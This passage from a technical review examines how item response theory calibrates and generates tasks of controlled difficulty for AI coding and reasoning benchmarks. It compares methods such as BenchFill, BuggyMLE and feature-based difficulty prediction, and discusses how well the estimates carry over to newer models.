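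This is a high success rate, but most of the new tasks were slight modifications of tasks that were already hard. An exact copy of a hard task would also have scored above 0.5. A better test would compare each new task with its original to see how much difficulty the constraint added. The method also targets only "hard", and its results range from 0.31 to 0.89, so it couldn't reliably fill a gap between, say, 0.60 and 0.65. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out the experiment and mentions generation only as a possible use of the estimates.

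### Setting difficulty by the number of bugs

A builder can control difficulty more finely by changing something countable. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks in machine learning engineering, where the program to be repaired trains and tests another AI model. An AI agent explores a working repository and adds bugs, for example to the code that loads the data or trains the model. A second agent must then find and repair them without seeing the original code. The builder sets the difficulty with a budget for how many files, lines and separate places in the code the first agent must change.

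Wu and colleagues chose the budget based on a comparison of eight coding benchmarks. They found that the size and complexity of the required change were more strongly linked to a benchmark's average solve rate than codebase size was. They then made four versions of each of 22 repositories, with roughly 1, 5, 10 and 50 bugs. The best solve rate among 14 models fell from 95% on the easiest versions to 9% on the hardest.

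A builder can therefore lower the solve rate by adding bugs, but this may not produce the kind of difficulty an evaluator wants. Suppose a model independently repairs each bug with 95% probability. Its chance of repairing all of them is 77% for five bugs, 60% for ten and 8% for 50. The 50-bug version would look extremely hard even though none of its bugs was harder than the one in the easiest version. Such a task measures whether a model can work through a long list without a mistake. That skill is useful in an engineer, but a model that has it might still fail on one subtle bug.

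The number of bugs also doesn't show where a task falls on an ability scale. To fill a gap in an IRT scale with these tasks, a builder would still have to calibrate them on models of known ability, then adjust the budget until the estimated difficulty fell in the gap.

### Rewarding a match with predicted difficulty

Truong and colleagues trained a question generator that takes a target difficulty as input. An adaptive test could then use it to generate a question aimed at the current ability estimate, instead of searching a list for the closest one.

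They first fitted a Rasch model to results from 172 language models on 22 sets of questions, none about programming. Calibrating every new question on many models would be too slow for training a generator, so they also built a program that predicts a question's difficulty from its text.

The training had two stages. First, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, learned from existing questions, each labelled with its source and predicted difficulty. It then practised writing questions for given targets, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, adjusted it according to the reward

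r = −|f(q) − z|

where q is the new question, f(q) is its predicted difficulty and z is the target. If the target is 1.0 and the predicted difficulty is 0.8, the reward is −0.2. A perfect match gets 0, the highest possible reward. After training, the generator writes 64 candidates for each target, and the program keeps the one with the closest predicted difficulty.

The average error was 0.12 on the training set and 0.15 on the test set, almost ten times smaller than with the first stage of training alone. This error is the distance between the target and the *predicted* difficulty, so if the question in the example above actually has a difficulty of 2.0, its reward is still −0.2 and its error is still 0.2. Keeping the best of 64 candidates also makes a small error more likely. If the candidates' predicted difficulties were spread evenly over four units of the scale, the closest would typically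 be about 0.03 from the target.

The team tested some of the generated questions on real models. They generated two sets of 1,000 questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark on which a model passes by refusing an unsafe request, and ran 35 language models on these and the original questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They used 27 models for calibration and kept eight for testing. For those eight, ability estimates from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with estimates from the original ones.

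This correlation is uncertain because it comes from only eight models, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.96. It also compares the models' abilities rather than the questions' difficulties. A generator that ignored its targets could get the same correlation, as long as its questions were about safety and covered a reasonable range. Plotting each question's measured difficulty against the requested difficulty would show whether the targets work.

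### Filling gaps with measured difficulty

BenchFill, the method Sun and colleagues developed to fill gaps in the difficulty scale, measures every candidate by having real models attempt it:

1. The program sets the target at the midpoint of a gap, and picks the four existing questions whose difficulties are closest to it.
2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them four times. Its prompt includes the target and up to 16 nearby questions with their difficulties, half of them easier than the target and half harder.
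3. GPT-5.4 checks the answers, and the program discards any question whose answer is wrong.
4. The 12 language models that calibrated the original benchmark attempt each new question, and the program estimates its difficulty from the results.
5. The new questions join the pool, so the closest ones can serve as starting points in the next round.
6. The search stops when a question is within 0.01 of the target on the 0-to-1 scale, or after eight rounds. People then review the best question before it joins the benchmark.

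Because step 4 treats the models' abilities as known, only one number has to be estimated, the new question's difficulty b. The program chooses the b that maximizes

Σ [cⱼ log pⱼ + (Kⱼ − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is model j's chance of success under the Rasch model, Kⱼ is its number of attempts and cⱼ its number of successes. The maximum is at the difficulty where the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Suppose three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each make four attempts and succeed 0, 1 and 3 times. With b = 0.80, the expected numbers are about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.2, which add up to the observed total of 4. The question gets a place on the old scale, and no other estimate has to change.

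One limitation is that the estimate depends only on the total number of successes, not on which models succeeded. If the weakest model had succeeded three times and the strongest never, the estimate would still be 0.80, and the question would match the target equally well. BenchFill therefore controls difficulty but not discrimination, and the same is true of the generator that Truong and colleagues trained. A builder could add a rule that rejects any candidate on which weaker models do better than stronger ones.

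Sun and colleagues tested BenchFill on eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic, biology and instruction following, and filled three gaps in each. For comparison, they had the same language model write the same number of questions for the same targets, but it started from randomly chosen questions and had no nearby examples or further rounds. The table shows how much each method reduced the sum of the three largest gaps. The last column shows the largest reduction possible with three new questions, which would require each to land exactly in the middle of the largest remaining gap.

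| Benchmark | Comparison method | BenchFill | Perfect placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 6.9% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Gaokao2023en (exam mathematics) | 11.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 24.5% | 35.2% | 35.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 14.9% | 21.1% | 23.4% |
| Average of all eight | 17.52% | 32.67% | 35.06% |

The chosen questions were 0.005 from their targets on average, compared with 0.048 for the other method. On most benchmarks, higher targets led to harder questions even in the first round, and later rounds brought the questions closer to the target. GPT-4 had failed with tasks labelled only easy or hard. BenchFill's language model is newer and also gets numerical examples, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

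The method can't be as precise as the figure of 0.005 suggests. Each attempt contributes at most 0.25 to the information about a question's difficulty. With 12 models and 32 attempts each, as in the original calibration of AIME24, the standard error of a difficulty is at least 0.10 on the IRT scale. With four attempts each, as for IFEval, it is at least 0.29. If a benchmark's difficulties span eight units, these become 0.013 and 0.036 on the 0-to-1 scale, both larger than 0.005. The program also picks the candidate that appears closest to the target, so part of its apparent accuracy is luck. Measuring the chosen question's difficulty again with fresh attempts would give a fairer figure. Even so, an error of a few hundredths is small compared with a gap of 0.15 or more.

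All 24 final questions passed review by at least three human experts. Sun and colleagues also used the method to expand four sets of competition mathematics questions, for instance AMC23 from 40 questions to 80, and released the results.

### A test on models in training

Narrower gaps are useful only if they help people notice improvements. To test this, Sun and colleagues took three 30-question mathematics benchmarks and, for each, trained one model to improve at difficulties inside a gap. They tested each model before and after training, with 32 attempts per question. The original benchmarks detected none of the three improvements. Adding one BenchFill question to each benchmark made all three detectable, while adding a question from the comparison method made none detectable.

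The size of the effect on the new question can be calculated from the reported averages. On AIME24, the model's average score rose by 0.104 percentage points on the original 30 questions and by 2.419 points when the new question was included. The new question must account for the difference, so the success rate on it rose by about 72 points. The same calculation gives 84 points for AIME25 and 100 for AIME26, where the model went from failing every attempt at the new question to passing every one.

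These jumps are surprisingly large for what the team calls mild training, especially since scores on the other 30 questions hardly changed. Training on material close to the added question would produce the same pattern. The experiment confirms that a question inside a gap can reveal an improvement that the rest of the benchmark misses, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often leads to such narrow improvements.

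### What a coding version would need

None of the eight benchmarks tests code, though HumanEval and SWE-bench-Mini both have a wide gap that one well-placed task would cut in half.

The first difficulty is that a coding task needs a reference solution and a set of tests, while a mathematics question needs only one correct answer. If a language model adds a requirement to the prompt, the solution and the tests must change too. For short functions, a builder could follow AutoCodeBench's order, changing the solution first, running it to get the expected outputs, and rewriting the description last. For repository tasks, planting a new bug in a working project avoids building a new environment for each candidate. In both cases, BenchFill's calibration would replace a filter based on a single model.

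The check for faults would also have to be stricter than in mathematics, because a broken test can make an easy task appear to have the target difficulty.

Calibration also costs more for code. BenchFill can produce up to 128 candidates per gap (16 per round for eight rounds). For HumanEval, Sun and colleagues used 12 models with four attempts each, so a full search would need up to 6,144 short programs, which is affordable. Ge and colleagues' figures imply an average cost of 70 cents to a dollar per task on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, even one attempt by each of 12 agents at 128 candidates would cost roughly $1,100 to $1,500 per gap, and it would give a standard error of at least 0.58 per task. It would be cheaper to try each candidate on a few agents first and make more attempts only on those that look promising.

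An alternative to generating tasks is to calibrate fresh ones from real projects until one falls in the gap. Badertdinov and colleagues already have 32,079 such tasks. If their difficulties were spread evenly over the scale, a random sample of 128 would have a 92% chance of including at least one within 0.01 of a given target, so generation would be unnecessary. But a gap often exists because tasks of that difficulty are rare. If they were a tenth as common, the chance would fall to 23%, and rewriting tasks from the edges of the gap would probably be a better use of the same budget.

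## Do the estimates hold for models that did not produce them?

A benchmark builder who calibrates tasks on a dozen models will want to use the estimates for models released next year. That works only if difficulty and discrimination are properties of the tasks and do not depend on which models attempted them. Otherwise, the estimates could be wrong for each new generation of models.

Some dependence on the group is harmless, because the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Suppose two evaluators calibrate the same tasks on different groups of models, and each sets their group's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. On the first scale, the second group has an average ability of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A task with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2 on the first scale then has b = (1 − 2) / 0.5 = −2 and a = 2 × 0.5 = 1 on the second. Each model's predicted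 chance of success on the task is the same on both scales.

The same formula converts every task's difficulty from one group of models to the other, so plotting the two sets of difficulties against each other should give a straight line, apart from noise. The disagreement is about how far real tasks fall from that line.

### How many models it takes

TaskEval measured each task with 90 attempts by each of five models. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each pass rate would be at most about 0.05. But discrimination describes how the pass rate changes from weaker models to stronger ones, and five models give only five points for estimating that change, however many attempts each one makes.

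TaskEval's starting value for a task's discrimination is the correlation, r, between the models' abilities and their pass rates on the task. The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n models. If r is 0.8 and n is 5, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48, which converts back to correlations from −0.28 to 0.99. The evaluator can't even be sure that stronger models do better on the task.

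| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

These intervals assume that the models are unrelated to each other. Real models often share training data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

With so few models, a sound task can get a negative discrimination by chance. This may have happened with some of the four tasks that TaskEval flagged but in which Tambon and colleagues found no fault.

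Difficulty is easier to estimate. Sun and colleagues checked whether 12 models were enough by removing one at a time and estimating the difficulties again from the other 11. The correlation between the new and original estimates averaged 0.99 on both HumanEval and MBPP+ and never fell below 0.97. The lowest correlation on any of the 21 benchmarks they checked was 0.91, on a logic test.

The check shows that no single unusual model determines the estimates. But the two sets of difficulties are always estimated with 11 models in common, so much of their agreement comes from shared data. Comparing difficulties calibrated on the six weakest models with those calibrated on the six strongest would be a harder test. The check also covers only difficulty and leaves out the four agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench-Mini.

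### One, two or three parameters

If a group is too small to estimate discrimination well, an IRT model without discrimination may predict results as accurately as one that includes it. Truong and colleagues tested this by hiding 20% of the results in their response matrix, fitting IRT models to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones.

They scored the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 for two successes and 0.7 and 0.2 for two failures give an AUC of 0.75, because three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions that are all too high can still get a high AUC.

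Neither the two-parameter model nor a three-parameter model that allows for lucky guesses did better than the Rasch model. Truong and colleagues think this is probably because they had too few language models, so the extra parameters could easily fit noise. Their study included 172 language models, but each of the 22 datasets had results from only 32 to 135 of them, with a median of 63.

Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison that includes code. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is

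BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability of the observed results under the fitted model. Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to earn its place by improving the fit.

| Benchmark | BIC, one parameter | BIC, two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5,188 | 5,376 |
| MBPP+ | 14,222 | 15,778 |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 1,624 | 1,876 |

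The Rasch model performed best on these three benchmarks and on 18 of the other 22. The remaining four test mathematics, and the program had trouble fitting the two-parameter model reliably on them.

The HumanEval tasks probably still differ in discrimination, but 12 language models are too few to justify a separate value for each task. If the 1,968 pairs of model and task count as the observations, the penalty for 164 extra discrimination parameters is about 1,240 points. The two-parameter model lost by only 188 points, so it must have fitted the results considerably better than the simpler model.

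Selecting tasks by difficulty alone is therefore safer for a test builder with a dozen models. A larger group, such as the 134 agents that Liu and colleagues used for SWE-bench Verified, makes it more feasible to use discrimination as well, but even their discrimination estimates depended on the mix of old and new agents.

### One ability or several

In the Rasch model, the order of task difficulty is the same for every language model. The two-parameter model lets the order change with ability, but two language models of equal ability must still have the same chance of solving each task. Real language models may not meet this condition. If some are good at SQL and others at number sequences, the estimated difficulty of the SQL tasks will be lower in a group with more SQL specialists, and the estimates will not carry over to a group with fewer.

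For general benchmarks, assuming that each language model has a single ability makes predictions slightly but noticeably worse. When Truong and colleagues gave each model one ability for all 22 datasets, the AUC on hidden results was 0.83. It was 0.87 when they gave each model a separate ability for each dataset.

The loss seems even smaller for agentic coding. Ge and colleagues fitted one IRT model to four coding benchmarks together, using the same abilities for all four. Its AUC was 0.913 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.912 on GSO, a benchmark about making programs run faster. Models fitted to each benchmark alone reached 0.918 and 0.916. All of these models were tested on results already used to fit them, so the AUCs measure how well one ability describes known results, not how well it predicts new ones. The small difference is still informative, because fixing a bug and speeding up a program could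 easily have required quite different abilities.

Results on individual tasks fit the assumption less well. For every task and pair of models, Sun and colleagues checked whether the model with the higher overall score did worse on that task. They also checked how frequently each model solved an easier task less often than a harder one.

| Benchmark | Stronger model did worse | Easier task solved less often |
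|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| MBPP+ | 22.6% | 23.5% |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 11.2% | 10.3% |

Luck explains some of these reversals. If two models have chances of 0.6 and 0.7 on a task and each makes four attempts, as on HumanEval, the weaker one will get more successes about 25% of the time. On three sets of competition mathematics questions, the stronger model did worse in only 4% to 6% of cases, but each model made 32 attempts per question, so luck had less effect. Simulating results from the fitted Rasch model would show how many reversals to expect if that model were correct.

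TaskEval found that weaker models outperformed stronger ones on a topic in ClassEval, adding items to a data structure. A second ability could explain this, but it may not be a coding skill. On both ClassEval and BigCodeBench-Hard, some weaker models passed tasks that stronger ones failed because they took the prompt literally. If the second ability mostly measures how literally a model reads a prompt, fixing the prompts and tests would be better than adding that ability to the IRT model.

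Sun and colleagues tried fitting two and three abilities on the smaller benchmarks, but separate runs of the fitting program mostly disagreed. The usual measure of this disagreement should be below 1.05, but with two abilities it was 1.58 for HumanEval, 2.24 for MBPP+ and 1.48 for SWE-bench-Mini. A dozen or so models are too few to estimate more than one ability, so these results don't show whether one is enough for code.

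### Models stronger than the calibration group

Calibration is least reliable for tasks that no current model solves, which are the ones that matter most for testing the next generation. Suppose the strongest model in a group has an ability of 1 and fails a task on all four attempts. That would happen 60% of the time if the task's difficulty were 3 and 93% of the time if it were 5, so the failures barely help to distinguish the two. But a new model with an ability of 4 would have a 73% chance of solving the task in the first case and a 27% chance in the second. Ge and colleagues left out tasks that no agent had solved when they compared difficulties across their four benchmarks.

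The estimates are more reliable for models within the calibrated range. Truong and colleagues left one model out of the calibration, then estimated its ability from 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. On the three datasets they show, the range of IRT estimates included the ability measured on the full dataset. Average scores split into two clusters, one for the easy subsets and one for the hard ones, and neither included the right value. But the left-out model came from the same pool as the others, so this did not test the estimates on a new generation of models.

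*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested score estimates on stronger models. It compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full score from at most 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. The methods could use complete results from "source" models to estimate the scores of "target" models.

The methods worked well when Zhang and colleagues divided the models at random. Compared with the simplest method, which averages the results on 50 random questions, an IRT method from tinyBenchmarks reduced the average error by 29.9%. Fitting a regression to predict the full score from the answers to random questions reduced it by 37.2%, so choosing questions carefully mattered less than using the answers well.

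When the best models were the targets and weaker ones were the sources, as when a developer tests a new model, most of the methods no longer beat the simple average. These methods learn how results on a few questions relate to the full score, and what they learn applies mainly to models that behave like the sources. Errors were larger for targets whose answers agreed less with those of the source models.

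One method kept an advantage. It predicts the target's result on every question from the source models' results, then uses the predictions only to correct the simple average:

estimate = S + (1 − n/N)(U − V)

Here S is the target's score on n random questions out of N, V is its average predicted score on those questions, and U is its average predicted score on the unused ones. With 50 questions out of 1,000, S = 0.60, V = 0.62 and U = 0.55, the sample appears easier than the rest, so the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.53. If the predictions are useless, U − V still averages about zero over many random samples, so they add little bias. The gains were modest and shrank as the targets outperformed the sources by wider margins.

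Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose questions whose results are informative about the full score but overlap little with each other. With 30 source models, their method beat earlier ones, including the regression on random questions, though it struggled with very few source models. Predicting the full score with a regression that takes pairs of questions into account also greatly improved the older methods.

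*Zipbench* (2026) gives a more favorable result for stronger models. Short tests built from the weakest 75% of models estimated the scores of the stronger ones with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. When tests were built from stronger models and used on weaker ones, the error was 3.0 points. For tinyBenchmarks, it was 3.9 points in both cases. The comparison doesn't include plain random sampling, which is the method to beat for stronger models.

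Ranking models from a subset of tests is easier than estimating their scores accurately. The subset may be easier than the full benchmark for every model, which raises all the scores but needn't change their order. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) identifies this shared shift as a major source of large errors, and shows that testing more models doesn't average it away. If each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 3 points and an independent part with a standard deviation of 4, the average error over M models has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²/M). That is 3.6 points for four models and 3.0 for a hundred.

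*HoloCosm* (2026) used the results of six weaker models to choose subsets of tasks, then tested how well those subsets ranked stronger models. On two of the three benchmarks, small chosen subsets ranked the stronger models better than random subsets did. One of the two was Widget2Code, where models write code for interface widgets. On the third benchmark, WorkBench, the chosen subsets were about as good as random ones. Old results can therefore help evaluators rank new models, but evaluators can't rely on them for every benchmark.

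*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, warns that an old subset may not separate newer models well, because they may succeed on different tasks than earlier models did. It recommends releasing recalibrated versions without the tasks that have become too easy or proved faulty.

### Separate abilities for language models and scaffolds

A coding agent can also be new because someone has put a familiar language model into a familiar scaffold for the first time. Ge and colleagues handle this case by giving each part its own ability:

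P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

where β is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Rasch model. A language model with an ability of 1.0, in a scaffold with an ability of 0.5, has a 57% chance on a task of difficulty 1.2. In a scaffold with an ability of −0.5, its chance is 33%. The formula assumes that switching between these two scaffolds changes the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7, for every language model and every task.

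The formula was tested on held-out agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared among the remaining agents, but never together. The baseline used the remaining agents' success rate on each task as its prediction, so it predicted the same result for weak and strong agents.

| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Separate abilities | IRT fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
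| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

On SWE-bench Verified, accounting for an agent's language model and scaffold reduced the share of success-failure pairs in the wrong order from 14.8% to 7.0%. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the scaffold, because the baseline ignores both. A baseline that used only the language model's ability would show what the scaffold adds.

It is also unclear whether the abilities of the language model and the scaffold add up. When the team predicted randomly hidden results on SWE-bench Verified, the sum of the two abilities had an AUC of 0.939, and the larger of the two alone had 0.937. With enough varied combinations, such different formulas should give different predictions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 38 language models in 112 combinations, or about three scaffolds per language model, and Ge and colleagues suggest that this small number may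 explain why their restriction reduces accuracy so little.

Many of the scaffold ability estimates are uncertain for a similar reason. Of the 72 scaffolds in the analysis of all four benchmarks, 46 appeared in only one agent. These scaffolds tended to get a high ability estimate if that agent used a strong language model, so ranking scaffolds by these estimates would be a mistake.

Ge and colleagues warn that the formula may stop working as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds. Training could give such a pair an advantage that neither part has elsewhere. The formula has no term for this, so the fit would attribute some of the advantage to the language model and overestimate its success in other scaffolds. The method also can't make predictions for a completely new language model or scaffold, so it doesn't help with the first agent built on a new generation of models.

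### Calibrating on one generation and testing on the next

The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to calibrate on older agents and test on newer ones:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and estimate every task's difficulty and discrimination from agents released before it.
2. Run the later agents on every task, and estimate the difficulties again from their results alone.
3. Plot the new difficulties against the old ones. If difficulty belongs to the tasks, the points should lie close to a straight line.
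4. Use the old estimates to choose small subsets, and check whether they rank the later agents better than random subsets of the same size.

Some scatter around the line would come from noise. To find out how much, the evaluator could split the later agents into two random halves and compare the task difficulties estimated from each. Tasks whose estimated difficulty differs much more between generations than between halves would be the ones whose difficulty depends on the group of agents tested. If these tasks came mostly from a few topics, that would be evidence that the tasks measure more than one ability.

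The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard already covers agents from 2023 to 2025, so much of this would require no new runs. But some of its solutions have leaked, and if later models have memorized the fix for a hard task, the task will seem to have become easier even though it is just as hard for a model that hasn't seen the fix. A benchmark built from private code, such as DeepSWE, would give a cleaner test, but someone would have to run several generations of agents on it.

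## Can a task's difficulty be known before models attempt it?

Generating tasks to a target difficulty is cheap only if the builder can roughly estimate a task's difficulty without running models on it. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so calibrating 500 similar new tasks on a dozen agents would cost $4,200 to $6,000. Truong and colleagues' question generator avoided such costs by relying on predicted difficulties, but its questions were not about code.

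### Developers' estimates

One way to judge a task's difficulty beforehand is to ask programmers. Tambon and colleagues compared TaskEval's difficulty estimates with the opinions of paid developers. In a pilot study, the researchers asked ten developers to write the programs, but several used language models against the rules. So in the main study, the researchers asked developers only to estimate how long each task would take them.

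The team sampled 120 of its 364 tasks, 60 from each benchmark, and had five developers rate each one. Each developer read several prompts for the task, summarized the task, chose a time estimate from one minute to more than 40 minutes, and explained the choice. If the five agreed closely enough, their median estimate became the task's rating. Otherwise, five new developers rated the task after seeing the first group's estimates and comments. Only six tasks needed a second round.

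Tambon and colleagues then sorted the IRT difficulties into the same categories and measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average disagreement / average disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the number of categories between a task's two ratings. The chance value is the average disagreement if the developers' ratings were paired with the models' ratings at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the ratings are 1.2 categories apart on average and random pairing would put them 1.5 apart, kappa is 1 − 1.2/1.5 = 0.2.

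Kappa was 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval, so the ratings were only 21% and 14% closer than chance. Developers and models also differed on which benchmark was harder. Developers estimated 20 minutes or more for 40% of ClassEval tasks but only 17% of HumanEval+ tasks, while the median difficulty for the models was slightly lower on ClassEval.

Part of the disagreement may come from the categories. Half of the HumanEval+ difficulties are below 0.19, so many tasks probably fell into the lowest categories. A rank correlation would have avoided this problem. Moving all the developers' ratings up by one category left kappa unchanged, and moving them down gave a similar result, so the ratings weren't simply all too low or too high.

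These are some of the largest disagreements, on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 5:

| Task | Benchmark | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a string to an MD5 code | HumanEval+ | 2 | 0 |
| Write XML files | ClassEval | 3 | 0 |
| Find the prime factors of an integer | HumanEval+ | 3 | 1 |
| SQL request on age | ClassEval | 1 | 4 |
| List with sentences as elements | HumanEval+ | 2 | 5 |

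MD5 is a standard way to turn text into a short string of characters, and Python has a ready-made function for it. Developers were instructed to include the time it takes to look up a concept or learn a library, but a model that has seen the function many times doesn't need that time. The SQL task's rating may have a different cause. Its tests may reject correct queries, and a developer who only estimates the time doesn't have to pass them.

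The fix_spaces task requires a function that replaces each space in a text with an underscore, but any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. Developers gave a median estimate of five minutes and called the task basic text manipulation with a simple special case. Its difficulty for the models was 0.96. The models tended to merge the two rules, turning a run of spaces into a dash followed by underscores. More generally, tasks with several conditions or convoluted prompts were harder for the models than the developers expected.

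### Human time and IRT difficulty

A later study, *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), found a close link between human effort and difficulty for models. It fitted a two-parameter IRT model to results from five benchmarks. One was a set of 170 tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. These tasks range from single actions on a computer to AI research projects, and each comes with the time a person with the relevant expertise needs to complete it.

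The team expected a straight line between IRT difficulty and the logarithm of human time. If a model's odds of success grow exponentially as models improve, its ability grows steadily, because ability is on a log-odds scale. METR had found that the length of task that models can complete also grows exponentially, so the logarithm of that length grows steadily too. Two quantities that both grow steadily over time are linearly related to each other. Since difficulty is on the same scale as ability, this gives

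log(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

On METR's tasks, this line explained 81% of the variation in log time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a ten-minute task would take about 51 minutes.

Liu, Gala and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on two other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median prediction rose with each category. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the time of the first human team to solve the challenge. But the fit was much looser than on METR's tasks, and explained 45% of the variation.

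BRIDGE predicts human completion time from model results, whereas a benchmark builder needs to predict difficulty from human time. The linear fit explains the same share of the variation in either direction, so log time also explains 81% of the variation in difficulty. The remaining 19% leaves a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations (the square root of 0.19), which is small enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones but too large to choose tasks that fill a narrow gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty. Timing experts on long tasks is also expensive, and may cost more than running the agents.

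### Why the two studies disagree

The developers in TaskEval only estimated how long they would need, while METR's times come largely from people who did the tasks. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the time categories on SWE-bench Verified are also developers' estimates, and they still roughly matched the models' results.

The range of task lengths probably matters more. METR's tasks differ so much in length that most would stay in the right order even if an expert's time were off by a factor of two. Most functions in HumanEval+ take minutes, so the same error would put many of them in the wrong order. If log times were only a quarter as spread out and the scatter around BRIDGE's line stayed the same, the share of variation explained would drop from 81% to 21%.

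TaskEval and BRIDGE also used different models. TaskEval used GPT-3.5 and four small models, so a mistake that several of them shared, such as merging the two rules in fix_spaces, could make a simple task look nearly impossible. BRIDGE used many more models, from GPT-2 to those of late 2025, so a mistake common to one generation has less effect on its difficulty estimates. fix_spaces may well be as easy for current models as it was for the developers.

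The two studies differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't establish how much each difference matters. A supervised experiment in which developers write the HumanEval+ functions without AI, combined with a new calibration on current models, would help separate the effects.

### A regression from task features

Instead of asking for an overall opinion, a builder can collect many facts about each task and let a regression work out which ones go with difficulty. Ge and colleagues did this for four agentic coding benchmarks:

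1. They fitted a Rasch model to existing results, which gave each task a difficulty β.
2. They turned each task into numbers in two ways. For an embedding, a language model read the task and its reference solution, and the team took the long list of numbers that represents this text inside the model. For a rubric, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the task on 12 criteria, such as how much specialized knowledge it needs, how precisely the issue describes the error, and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the codebase as an agent and graded three more.
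3. They fitted a linear formula that predicts β from these numbers.
4. For a new task, the formula gives a predicted difficulty, and the Rasch model converts this and an agent's known ability into a chance of success.

Step 3 uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant c that minimize

Σ(βⱼ − w·fⱼ − c)² + λ‖w‖²

where fⱼ is the list of numbers for task j. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the team set by testing on held-out tasks. The penalty is necessary because an embedding contains far more numbers than a benchmark has tasks, so a formula without it could fit the old tasks perfectly and fail on new ones.

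In an invented example with only two criteria, predicted difficulty is −2 + 0.5 × solution complexity + 0.3 × specialized knowledge. A task graded 4 for solution complexity and 3 for specialized knowledge has a predicted difficulty of 0.9, and an agent with an ability of 1 would have a 52% chance of solving it.

To test the method, Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of a benchmark's tasks at a time and predicted the results on them. The table shows the AUC, the share of success-failure pairs that the predictions rank correctly. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate for every task, so it accounts for differences between agents but not between tasks. The upper bound is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones.

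| Benchmark | Baseline | Embedding | Rubric | Both | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The combined features cover 54% of the distance from the baseline to the upper bound on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench. Fifteen rubric grades do about as well as the much longer embedding, and a builder can read them to see why a task's predicted difficulty is high.

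Predicting results on an entirely new benchmark is harder. The team fitted the formula to three benchmarks, with separate abilities for language models and scaffolds, and predicted the results on the fourth. On SWE-bench Pro, the rubric reached an AUC of 0.696, compared with a baseline of 0.571 and an upper bound of 0.913. On GSO, it reached 0.743, compared with a baseline of 0.637 and an upper bound of 0.912. Adding the embedding made both results worse, perhaps because embeddings also capture features specific to the old benchmarks. The rubric's results may be slightly too high, since the team had picked criteria that were useful across the benchmarks.

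AUC also doesn't show whether the predictions are all too high or too low. If every task on a new benchmark were two units harder than predicted, a builder relying on those predictions would generate tasks of the wrong difficulty. Ge and colleagues describe predictions for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate.

### What the solution, tests and repository add

A task with a short description can still take a lot of work. Ge and colleagues measured how much the rubric improves when the judge can use more than the problem statement. For each column of this table, they chose the 15 most useful criteria from the information available, so the last column differs slightly from the rubric results above.

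| Benchmark | Problem statement | + repository | + tests | + solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
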